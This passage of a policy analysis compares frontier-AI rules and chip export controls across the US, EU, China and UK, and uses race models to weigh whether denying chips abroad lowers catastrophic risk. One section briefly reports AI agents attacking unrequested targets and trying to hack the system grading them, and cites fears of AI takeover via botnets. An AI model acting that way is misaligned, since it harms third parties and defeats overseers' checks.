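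Of the developers' domestic requests, the administration pursued federal preemption of state AI laws hardest. OpenAI and Google asked for it in March 2025, and Trump signed an order against such laws that December. The companies still did not get preemption, because only Congress could grant it. Developers may have had more influence in Illinois, where OpenAI and Anthropic had both backed the state's audit law. Congress had not voted on the binding federal rules that both companies said they wanted.

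## The European Union, China and the United Kingdom compared

When OpenAI and Anthropic asked Congress for binding rules in 2026, both already had binding duties in the European Union. China makes companies register AI services before the public can use them, mostly to control content. The United Kingdom relies on voluntary testing, as the United States does, but restricts exports of far less technology.

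### The EU's duties on developers

The EU's AI Act applies directly in every member state. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The duties cover any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text of the provision, the Commission presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the American states' threshold. The 50,000 H100s in the earlier example, which needed 58 days to reach 10^26, would pass it in less than a week:

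10^25 ÷ (2 × 10^19) = 500,000 seconds, or just under six days

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The strict duties can therefore apply to a small but dangerous model, but only if someone notices it.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. If a company decides on 1 March to start a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations in April, it already knows that it will pass the threshold, so its notice is due by 15 March, before the run begins. No US state or federal law now gives officials this kind of warning. The company can argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, but the duties apply if the Commission disagrees.

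The duties themselves are in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a copy of the text. A developer must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests
- assess and reduce systemic risks that come from developing the model as well as from using it
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack

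The last duty covers an American company's data centre in Texas if the company offers the model in Europe. The security standards in the American export rules never covered such a data centre.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the main risks as chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Most of these fit the catastrophic-risk rationale well. The duties also depend on what a model can do rather than who made it. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer. The White House's voluntary framework, by contrast, leaves out open models.

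### How the Commission enforces them

The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can first negotiate with the developer and make the developer's promises binding. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that companies that break the rules face fines of up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. A first violation of any of the three American state laws costs at most $1 million.

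The EU AI Act does not require a licence, so a developer can train and release a model without waiting for approval. A company can also avoid the Act by not offering its model in the EU.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, sent its first formal questions in late August 2026, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq says the office asked more than 30 companies about training data and copyright, and sent a separate set of questions about safety and security. But Arab48 says the 30-odd companies were asked about safety and security, and that some of them were Chinese.

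In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including how many had occurred and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer of a general-purpose model by early December.

Enforcement may be the weak point. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission set up a new team of 38 people for this work in July. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff by 2030. In an open letter, Pour Demain and other groups also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results.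 Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, to December 2027 or later, but left the duties on frontier developers in force.

### Dutch licences for ASML

The EU has a common list of goods that need a licence to leave the bloc, and in November 2025 it added more chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing components. But national governments decide whether to grant the licences, and they can require them for other goods on public security grounds. The EU has no equivalent of the American presumption that officials will refuse licences to export powerful AI chips to China.

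The European Union's most important export restriction is the Dutch government's block on sales to China of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML makes. In 2019 the government let a licence for one such machine expire after the first Trump administration lobbied against the sale.

The Netherlands then extended its controls to older technology. From 1 September 2023, after talks with the United States and Japan, it required export licences for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines, which can also print advanced chips if a factory exposes each wafer several times. In September 2024 it added two older models that the United States was already restricting under American law. ASML then had to apply to the Dutch government for those licences instead of the American one, so the Netherlands partly took back a decision about its own industry. In April 2025 it added some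 measuring and inspection equipment. The rules are binding and cover exports to any country outside the EU, without naming China.

The Dutch government has refused to go as far as some American politicians want. In November 2026 it formally rejected the MATCH Act, which would put more pressure on allies, because of Dutch sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). The Dutch controls are therefore poor evidence of what the Netherlands would have done without American pressure.

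### Registration of AI services in China

China has no general AI law like the EU's, but since 15 August 2023 it has had binding rules on generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which officials take to include most general chatbots, the company must assess the service's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials call this registration a filing, but it works much like a licence because a company cannot normally launch a chatbot until they have accepted it. The regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

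An official Chinese technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks that companies test for, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination and breaches of privacy. A company must write at least 2,000 test questions and check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of them, and 90 per cent of those answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should not answer.

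A model could therefore give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. This may be enough to keep most political criticism out of a chatbot, but it would be a poor standard for preventing help with biological weapons, where a single useful answer could matter.

China's rules impose no obligations based on training compute. A company that trains a model with 10^26 operations and uses it only for its own research does not have to register it, because the rules exclude development that does not lead to a public service. But a company must register a small chatbot before launching it, even if training took a thousandth of that compute. China is therefore stricter than the EU about when a company may launch a product, but its officials have no general right to know about the largest training runs.

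China's written rules mostly concern what the public reads, though the state has other ways to get information and can pressure companies informally.

### China's controls on chip materials

China dominates the supply of several materials that chipmakers need, although it cannot withhold advanced AI chips from other countries. Its Commerce Ministry restricts exports of these materials under the 2020 Export Control Law and later regulations on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

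| Measure | Began | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
| Ban on dual-use goods for American military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare-earth elements | April 2025 | In force |
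| Wider controls on rare earths, including foreign-made goods | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China's October 2025 rules were the most ambitious. Much like the American foreign direct product rule, they covered goods made abroad, provided Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the value. Officials would have decided case by case on exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, for memory chips with 256 layers or more, and for AI research with potential military uses, according to a translation by CSET, the Georgetown University research centre. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* adds that officials would normally have refused exports to military users, and that the controls would have extended to companies at least half owned by those on China's control lists. A Korean company could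 have needed Beijing's permission to send a machine with Chinese magnets to an advanced chip factory in Arizona.

The newsletter Geopolitechs calls China's technical limits almost identical to those in BIS's controls on China. That is right for logic chips, but China's limit for memory was looser than that of BIS's 2022 rule, which started at 128 layers.

China officially justified the October 2025 rules on security grounds. A spokesperson quoted in China Daily, a state newspaper, said that some foreign activities had harmed "international peace and stability" and undermined non-proliferation. The dates suggest that bargaining mattered at least as much. The December 2024 ban came a day after Biden's memory controls, and the October rules came ten days after BIS extended its restrictions to companies half owned by listed ones. China suspended the most severe measures after Trump and Xi Jinping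 met in South Korea later that month.

The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports that China extended the suspension in November 2026 while the two governments negotiated over trade. An analyst quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) says that the new dates roughly match the end of the trade truce, and that licensing and the ban on military users continue. China can therefore still refuse exports, although it is not using all of its power to do so.

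### China's limits on its own access to chips

The Chinese government has also limited its own developers' computing power by discouraging them from buying Nvidia's chips, a policy with no American counterpart. In the summer of 2026, the government began to let in some of the H200s that Washington had licensed. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that officials approved deliveries one by one and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

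About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong that autumn, according to two anonymous sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion. That is more than seven times Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to October, so the company may not yet have counted most of them as sold. If the figure is right, Chinese officials were keeping out enough chips to perform 10^26 operations in under five days, assuming they ran at 40 per cent of peak speed, or about 2.4 × 10^20 operations a second.

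Chinese companies badly wanted H200s. By the end of October, a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland's unofficial market, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Officials preferred that companies use Chinese chips to run finished models, and had considered letting in fewer than 200,000 H200s for training. In *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026), analysts said the government wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

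China's restrictions on foreign chips look like industrial policy, because the government is steering its developers towards Huawei. It would have had no reason to do that if it were slowing them down for safety, and it would have let all the chips in if it cared only about having the best models next year.

### Voluntary testing in the United Kingdom

The UK has no law aimed at frontier developers. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the idea that July. The government does not appear to have introduced a bill as of December 2026. General laws, such as those on data protection and online safety, still apply to AI companies.

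The main public body in the United Kingdom is the AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It tests models such as Fable and Kimi K3 for dangerous abilities and studies how well their safeguards work, often before release. It relies on developers for early access to closed models but cannot compel them to grant access, and it cannot stop them from releasing a model that does badly in its tests.

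Britain resembles the United States in this respect, although it has put more money into testing. The institute's predecessor began with £100 million in 2023, while CAISI had about $10 million a year in 2026. More funding lets an institute run more tests, but it does not make it harder for developers to refuse them.

Britain's controls on technology going abroad are binding but modest. Companies need a licence to export goods on its strategic control lists. In April 2024 the government added several emerging technologies to the lists, including the know-how for making a new type of transistor used in the most advanced chips. The National Security and Investment Act of 2021 also lets ministers block deals that would transfer sensitive assets. In 2022 they used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. Britain has nothing like the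 American system of restricting exports of AI chips above a set processing power, and it has no rule on foreign companies that rent such chips remotely.

### Is the American combination unusual?

| | Binding duties on frontier developers | Power to stop a release | Outward measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None at federal level since January 2025; California's law in force, New York's and Illinois's from 2027 | No general federal power; Commerce used export law against Anthropic in June 2026 | Licences for AI chips, memory and chipmaking tools, with a presumption of denial for the best chips to China; rule on remote access since November 2026 |
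| European Union | Notification, testing, incident reports and security above 10^25 operations, enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, by restriction, withdrawal or recall; no prior approval | Common control list with national licences; Dutch licences for lithography machines |
| China | Assessment and registration of public services since August 2023; no compute threshold | Yes, for public services, before launch | Licences for chip materials; ban on American military users; stricter measures suspended until January 2027 |
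| United Kingdom | None specific to frontier models | No | Licences for some chip technology; power to block sensitive deals |

Of the four, only the United States combines very strict controls abroad with no binding central duties on frontier developers at home. Neither policy is as unusual on its own, since Britain requires as little of developers and China has written export rules that reach almost as far.

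One objection is that a country can deny chips to others only if it has some control over the chip supply. Britain designs some important processors but makes no leading AI chips, and most EU members make none either. They have little to withhold, so their restraint is almost no evidence that they fear China less or care more about trade.

The Dutch and Chinese records mostly support this objection. Both governments have a strong hold on part of the supply and use it, but in different ways. The Netherlands could do more damage to Chinese chipmaking than it has, for instance by cutting off service for machines already installed in China, and it has resisted American pressure to go further. ASML's sales in China probably explain much of this restraint. China has treated its controls largely as something to trade. Power over supply helps explain why a country has export controls, but it does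 not determine how strict they will be or what the country will accept in exchange for relaxing them.

The objection does not apply to domestic rules, because any government with a valuable market can regulate the companies that sell in it. The EU presents a similar problem, however. Apart from France's Mistral, nearly all the leading developers it regulates are American or Chinese, so much of the cost falls on foreign companies. European officials might have regulated less strictly if their own economy had depended on those developers.

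China is the more useful comparison because it has many leading developers and competes with the United States, yet it requires developers to register before they can launch a chatbot. Its reasons are largely political, and its tests would do little to prevent a catastrophe. Still, China shows that a government can compete in AI while requiring approval before a product launch.

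## Whether denial abroad with light rules at home can lower catastrophic risk

The United States could in principle make a catastrophe less likely by withholding chips from its rivals while regulating its own developers lightly. The best argument for this policy is that if Chinese developers are further behind, American developers have time to work more carefully without losing first place. But chip controls don't reduce the competition among American developers themselves.

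### How a longer lead could help

The argument has four steps:

1. Chip controls slow Chinese developers down.
2. American developers then have a longer lead.
3. A developer with a long lead can stop to test a model or fix a problem before a less careful rival catches up.
4. If only a few companies are at the frontier, and all of them answer to one government, they can agree on safety measures more easily than a larger group spread over several countries.

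Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made much of this argument in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would gain "a decisive economic and military advantage", as quoted in Lawfare. One section of the essay is titled "Maintaining a healthy lead will be decisive for safety", and he wanted that lead to be years rather than months.

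Anthropic makes a similar argument in a paper on two scenarios for 2028. It partly credits export controls for democracies' lead in compute, and says these countries' main task now is to avoid "squandering our advantage".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei explained what developers would do with the time. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of later ones. Current models are much more useful to study. Amodei believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spent it on alignment, the work of making models reliably do what people intend. He also wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China,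 according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

The steps are plausible, but a developer with a lead could use the extra time either to be careful or to get further ahead. The argument works only if something leads the developer to choose caution, such as a law, an agreement between companies, or a strong enough fear of disaster.

### What a ten-month lead is worth

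Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test results into an index of what language models can do. Its comparison of the United States and China found that every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months and a minimum of four.

Suppose the lead is four months and chip controls add another six. American developers as a group then have ten months, or about 43 weeks. The leading company has much less, because its closest rivals are also American. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place on the index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and early July 2026, and that a model typically kept it for about seven weeks. If the leading company stopped work for the whole ten months, another American company would probably overtake it in the second month, and a company that had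 not stopped would be building the most advanced models for the remaining 36 weeks.

The table gives the time American developers could stop before someone overtakes them.

| | Without the extra controls | With controls that add six months |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company stops alone | About 7 weeks | About 7 weeks |
| All American developers stop together | 4 months | 10 months |

The controls make a large difference if all American developers stop together, but none if one company stops alone. Epoch AI estimates that the top score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, American developers could together give up almost 12 points of progress before China caught up, while the leading developer could give up about two on its own before losing first place.

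Seven weeks is a rough measure of a company's lead. Epoch counts models, so a company can replace its own model at the top, and it may have a better one it has not released. Amodei says the gap between leading American developers is rarely more than a few months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Even if the leader had three months instead of seven weeks, both figures in the top row would become three months, and the chip controls would still add nothing to what the leader could do alone.

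Even ten months is less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. In this example, American developers would need help from China or much more effective controls to get that much time.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reached a similar result with a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

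A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's level of safety is

s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. Here Δ is the difference in capability between the leader and the team in second place.

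The formula comes from the second team's choice. To win, it has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which makes winning worth about s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It therefore cuts its safety when

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > Δ / e

The leader can be as careful as Δ / e without giving the second team a reason to take more risk and overtake it.

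The third team's capability does not appear in the formula. Suppose an American leader has a capability of 1.0, another American company 0.9 and a Chinese company 0.6, with enmity at its maximum of 1. The gap between the two American companies is 0.1, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. If chip controls reduce the Chinese company's capability to 0.3, the chance of disaster is still 90 per cent.

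Now suppose a law takes the second American company out of the race. The capability gap between the remaining American company and the Chinese company is 0.4 without the chip controls and 0.7 with them, so the controls cut the chance of disaster from 60 per cent to 30. I invented these capabilities to show the pattern, and the percentages are not forecasts.

The model also supports the fourth step of the argument, that fewer competitors are safer. If capabilities vary at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the average chance of disaster with n teams is n / (n + 1), or 83 per cent for five teams and 67 per cent for two. When each team knows only its own capability, however, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is more likely to be capable enough to win without cutting corners.

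One could object that American companies mind losing to each other much less than losing to China. Armstrong and colleagues give every pair of teams the same enmity, but their reasoning also works when enmity differs between pairs. If the second American company's enmity were only 0.1, that company would not stop the leader from taking full precautions, and the Chinese company would become the main constraint. The chip controls would then cut the chance of disaster from 60 per cent to 30 without any domestic law.

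Denying chips abroad could be enough if American developers hardly cared which of them came first, but they seem to care a great deal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes a few companies in an outright race for market share and investors' money, and notes that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei called for a slowdown.

Some later models leave more room for voluntary restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two equally capable companies can both pause while their AI systems are only a little more advanced than safety research can handle. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient companies all make a joint pause more likely. But for some levels of danger, racing and pausing are both stable, so each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

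*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) quantifies a similar problem. In a version of its game where players are either always safe or always unsafe, it is stable for everyone to be safe once the maximum risk of disaster reaches about 52 per cent. But it is also stable for everyone to be unsafe until that risk reaches about 92 per cent. A binding rule could help between those figures by giving each company good reason to expect the others to be careful.

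### What developers did in 2026

American developers had trouble controlling their own models in 2026, while they were ahead of China. The most serious known case was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei says the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Anthropic and other companies had similar but less severe incidents. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

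A longer lead over China would not have prevented these incidents by itself, because they happened during the leading companies' own work. It could have given the companies more time to investigate them and fix the causes.

Some companies did delay their work. OpenAI paused part of its training in August and again in September. In November Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It also held back general releases of new frontier models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, and that Anthropic would use the time to improve the model's security and alignment.

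These pauses are good evidence that some voluntary restraint is possible despite competition. They also fit the worked example rather well. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and it is slightly less than the seven weeks a model typically stays in the lead. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

Anthropic has also set itself a 14-day waiting period, during which it may not use a newly trained frontier model to help build later ones, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays Reuters' observation that Anthropic's own period is far shorter. Anthropic may have several reasons for the difference, but a company loses less by waiting longer if its competitors must wait too.

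Anthropic's safety policy also shows how competition limits such promises. In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company's commitments, which had included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, had "held up pretty well". In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

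The new policy supports part of the lead-time argument, since Anthropic indicated that it would be more willing to pause if it were well ahead. But chip controls on China give Anthropic no lead over American competitors such as Google or OpenAI. Because the leading company changes every couple of months, a company would seldom have the kind of lead the policy requires.

Trying to build a lead may also speed up the race. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier to raise safety standards, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety practices, which is a poor trade if the practices are still inadequate.

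### Would domestic rules give away the lead?

The usual objection to stricter rules at home is that China would catch up. Leavy (2026) is headlined *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and in September Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei himself called the possibility that China would not slow down his "toughest dilemma", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*.

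The objection is right that a slowdown uses up some of the lead. But according to the safety argument, the reason to have a lead is to use it, so a rule's value depends on how much time it takes and what it achieves. Writing a report or letting an auditor into the building should take little time. A 90-day wait could delay a company more, and repeated waits could add up. If three successive models each had to wait 90 days, the waits would total about nine of the ten months in the example, though the company could do other work in the meantime.

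A slowdown in America would probably slow China too. Chinese developers get much of their progress from distillation, which means training a model on another model's output, and from algorithms discovered in the United States. If American models stopped improving, they would have less to copy. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. The estimate is uncertain because the group wants a slowdown and spent only about a week on its proposals, but the mechanism is sound.

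Better security could preserve more of the American lead over China than speed does. AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep a determined government out of their systems. If so, Chinese spies may steal a much more capable model soon after a company races to build it. A company that slows down and uses the time to protect its weights could end up further ahead. The government could also relax the rules if China came close to overtaking the United States.

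Strict chip controls might also make China less careful, and this danger is harder to rule out. In the race experiment, falling behind drove unsafe development, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. The Chinese state media outlet Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook" because he wanted to combine a slowdown at home with tighter controls on China. The controls may make cooperation on safety harder, though this reaction does not show that China would refuse to cooperate.

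### Misuse by hostile states

Chip controls can also reduce catastrophic risk even if they give no one more time for safety work. A hostile government could cause a catastrophe by using AI for large cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons, even if its models did exactly what it asked. With fewer chips, that government could train fewer models and run fewer copies of them. Halving its computing power would roughly halve the number of copies of the same hacking agent it could run at once.

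This is a good reason for some chip controls, whatever American developers do with their lead, but not for light rules at home. A hostile government could also steal an American model, so a security standard for American developers would help protect against the same misuse. Under light rules, criminals and terrorists could also look for a carelessly protected American model. Chip controls also do not make an American developer less likely to lose control of its own model.

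The benefit is also limited by how far behind the hostile state is. Chinese models have trailed American ones by at most 14 months since 2023. A delay of that size gives defenders time to patch software or improve screening for dangerous DNA orders, but it helps only if they do that work, either voluntarily or because they are required to.

### When the combination would lower risk

Chip controls would reduce the risk from the race if they lengthened the American lead and the leading American developers slowed down together. Large chip sales to China would make a longer lead less likely. A joint slowdown would not necessarily require extensive regulation, since one enforceable rule on how fast frontier developers may proceed could do more than many reporting duties.

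Companies could try to agree on a pace among themselves. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent thought developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But competitors that agree to hold back their products may break competition law, and Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he also thinks voluntary rules are not enough, because a single company that ignored them could endanger everyone. The White House Accord has no penalty for a company that ignores it.

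Each company would also need to know that the others were really waiting. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace. Outside evaluators could help with both problems by confirming that a company was keeping to the rules without telling its rivals how good its models were. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six researchers from METR, a testing organisation, have had access at Anthropic similar to an employee's since mid-October.

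Developers would then have to spend the time on safety. AI Futures Project suggests requiring them to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Publication would discourage companies from passing off other work as safety research, because their competitors would get the results for free. A simpler option would bar developers from using any model less than nine months old to help with AI research.

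A domestic slowdown might still leave a great deal of risk. To illustrate its proposal, AI Futures Project supposes a 75 per cent chance that AI would take over irreversibly if development went at full speed, and that good domestic rules could reduce this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Many experts would put both figures far lower, but the group's case for an international agreement does not depend on them. Rules in one country can allow about a year of delay before a rival catches up, while an agreement that included China could allow much more.

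## Legal and political explanations of the gap

Officials who cared equally about beating China and about safety might have made much the same policy, so strict chip controls and light domestic rules do not prove that they cared more about beating China. Export law gave them a licensing power that they lacked at home, and foreign buyers have less political influence than American companies. Officials could also pressure a company in California without writing a rule, and they often disagreed among themselves.

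### What the executive can do without Congress

According to the Institute for Law & AI's July 2024 memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the president cannot set up a full licensing system for frontier AI without a new law, but has several powers that could achieve part of what such a system would.

| Power | What officials can do with it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Require a licence and refuse it | Covers only exports, re-exports, transfers abroad and releases to foreigners |
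| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Demand information | Cannot stop a training run |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Put government orders first and allocate goods and services | Courts might not accept a licensing system built on it |
| Defense Production Act, section 708 | Approve agreements between companies and shield them from antitrust suits | The companies have to agree |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Regulate transactions with a foreign interest | Does not cover deals between Americans |
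| Federal contracts and grants | Attach conditions to the money | A company can turn the money down |

The export power is also unusually easy to use because Title 50 of the U.S. Code (War and National Defense) exempts it from public comment and court review. The 1979 export law already had an exemption from court review. The National Academies wrote in 1991 that until recently Commerce's decisions had been nearly impossible to challenge effectively in court. That year the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, recommended repealing the exemption, but Congress put a similar one into the 2018 Act. These exemptions, which had nothing to do with AI, let BIS move quickly against chip exports in 2022.

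Legal authority explains the gap well for the Biden years, when officials licensed what they could and asked for reports on the rest. It explains the gap less well for 2026, because BIS issued its November rule even though Congress had not granted its request for power over remote access.

The June 2026 directive against Anthropic also had a weak legal basis. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the EAR's rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Fable's users did not receive even the object code. Officials were evidently willing to interpret export law very broadly when they wanted to act.

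### How far the Defense Production Act could stretch

Title I of the Defense Production Act is the closest thing to a domestic licensing power. It lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The Institute for Law & AI describes two ways to use this power as a partial licensing system. Officials could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met BIS's requirements, or order companies that didn't meet them to prioritise other work over dangerous models. For example, BIS might announce that nobody could buy more than 10,000 H100s a year without outside testing of the models they trained.

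This would be a far more aggressive use of the Defense Production Act than any recent one. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites research by James Baker, a former military appeals judge, finding that presidents have barely used the Act's allocation power since the Korean War.

A company could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before they let an agency claim a power of vast economic importance. The Supreme Court used it in February 2026 to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. A licensing system based on Title I might well have failed in court, and an administration may have decided not to try one simply because it had sound legal advice.

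Section 708 was a much safer option. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies, which then have a defence against antitrust suits. The Institute for Law & AI mentions agreements to pause or to set a pace for larger training runs. An administration concerned about a race between developers could have offered this protection without a new statute, but neither Biden nor Trump appears to have done so by December 2026. The lack of legal authority is therefore a good explanation for why there is no domestic licence, but a poor one for why weaker measures are also missing.

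### The First Amendment and the encryption rules

A domestic licence might also violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The closest precedent comes from export control. In the 1990s the government required a licence to publish encryption software online, because foreigners could download it. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued after the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. During the case, President Clinton moved these licences to the Commerce Department and the EAR, the regulations that now cover AI chips.

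In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence before publication was therefore a prior restraint, a form of censorship that courts rarely allow. The licensing scheme lacked the safeguards that might have saved it:

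- Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought publication was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy.
- They had 90 days to decide, but could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline.
- The applicant could not go to court if they refused.

Export law is convenient for controlling chips because it gives officials wide discretion and allows little court review. These features raise no First Amendment problem for chips, which are not speech, but they could make a licence requirement for publishing software unconstitutional.

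*Bernstein* is not binding, because the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, and the dispute ended before the court could rule. Rozenshtein (2024) explains in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that other courts have still followed much of the reasoning, including the Sixth Circuit in *Junger v. Daley* (2000).

Rozenshtein doubts that the reasoning for protecting source code as speech extends to model weights. The Ninth Circuit expressly left object code undecided, and weights resemble object code more than source code, since even an expert cannot read billions of numbers and see what they mean. The EFF, a digital rights group that challenged the encryption rules, thinks restricting AI models raises the same concerns about speech. Rozenshtein's argument seems stronger for the weights themselves, but he accepts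 that restricting them could violate the rights of people who need them to use a model.

Even a reporting duty carries some risk, because the First Amendment can also limit what the government can force a company to disclose. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) describe California as an early test case.

The First Amendment cannot explain why officials were stricter about exporting models than about releasing them at home. The Ninth Circuit held that limiting a rule to exports does not reduce the burden on speech, because the right belongs to the American speaker, not the foreign listener. If model weights are speech, the Diffusion Rule's licence requirement for exporting them raised a similar problem to a domestic one, and BIS issued the rule anyway.

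The EAR generally does not cover software that its developer has published without restrictions. BIS may therefore have exempted open-weight models from the rule partly because it had little legal choice, and not only because controlling them would achieve little.

### Votes, lobbying and Nvidia

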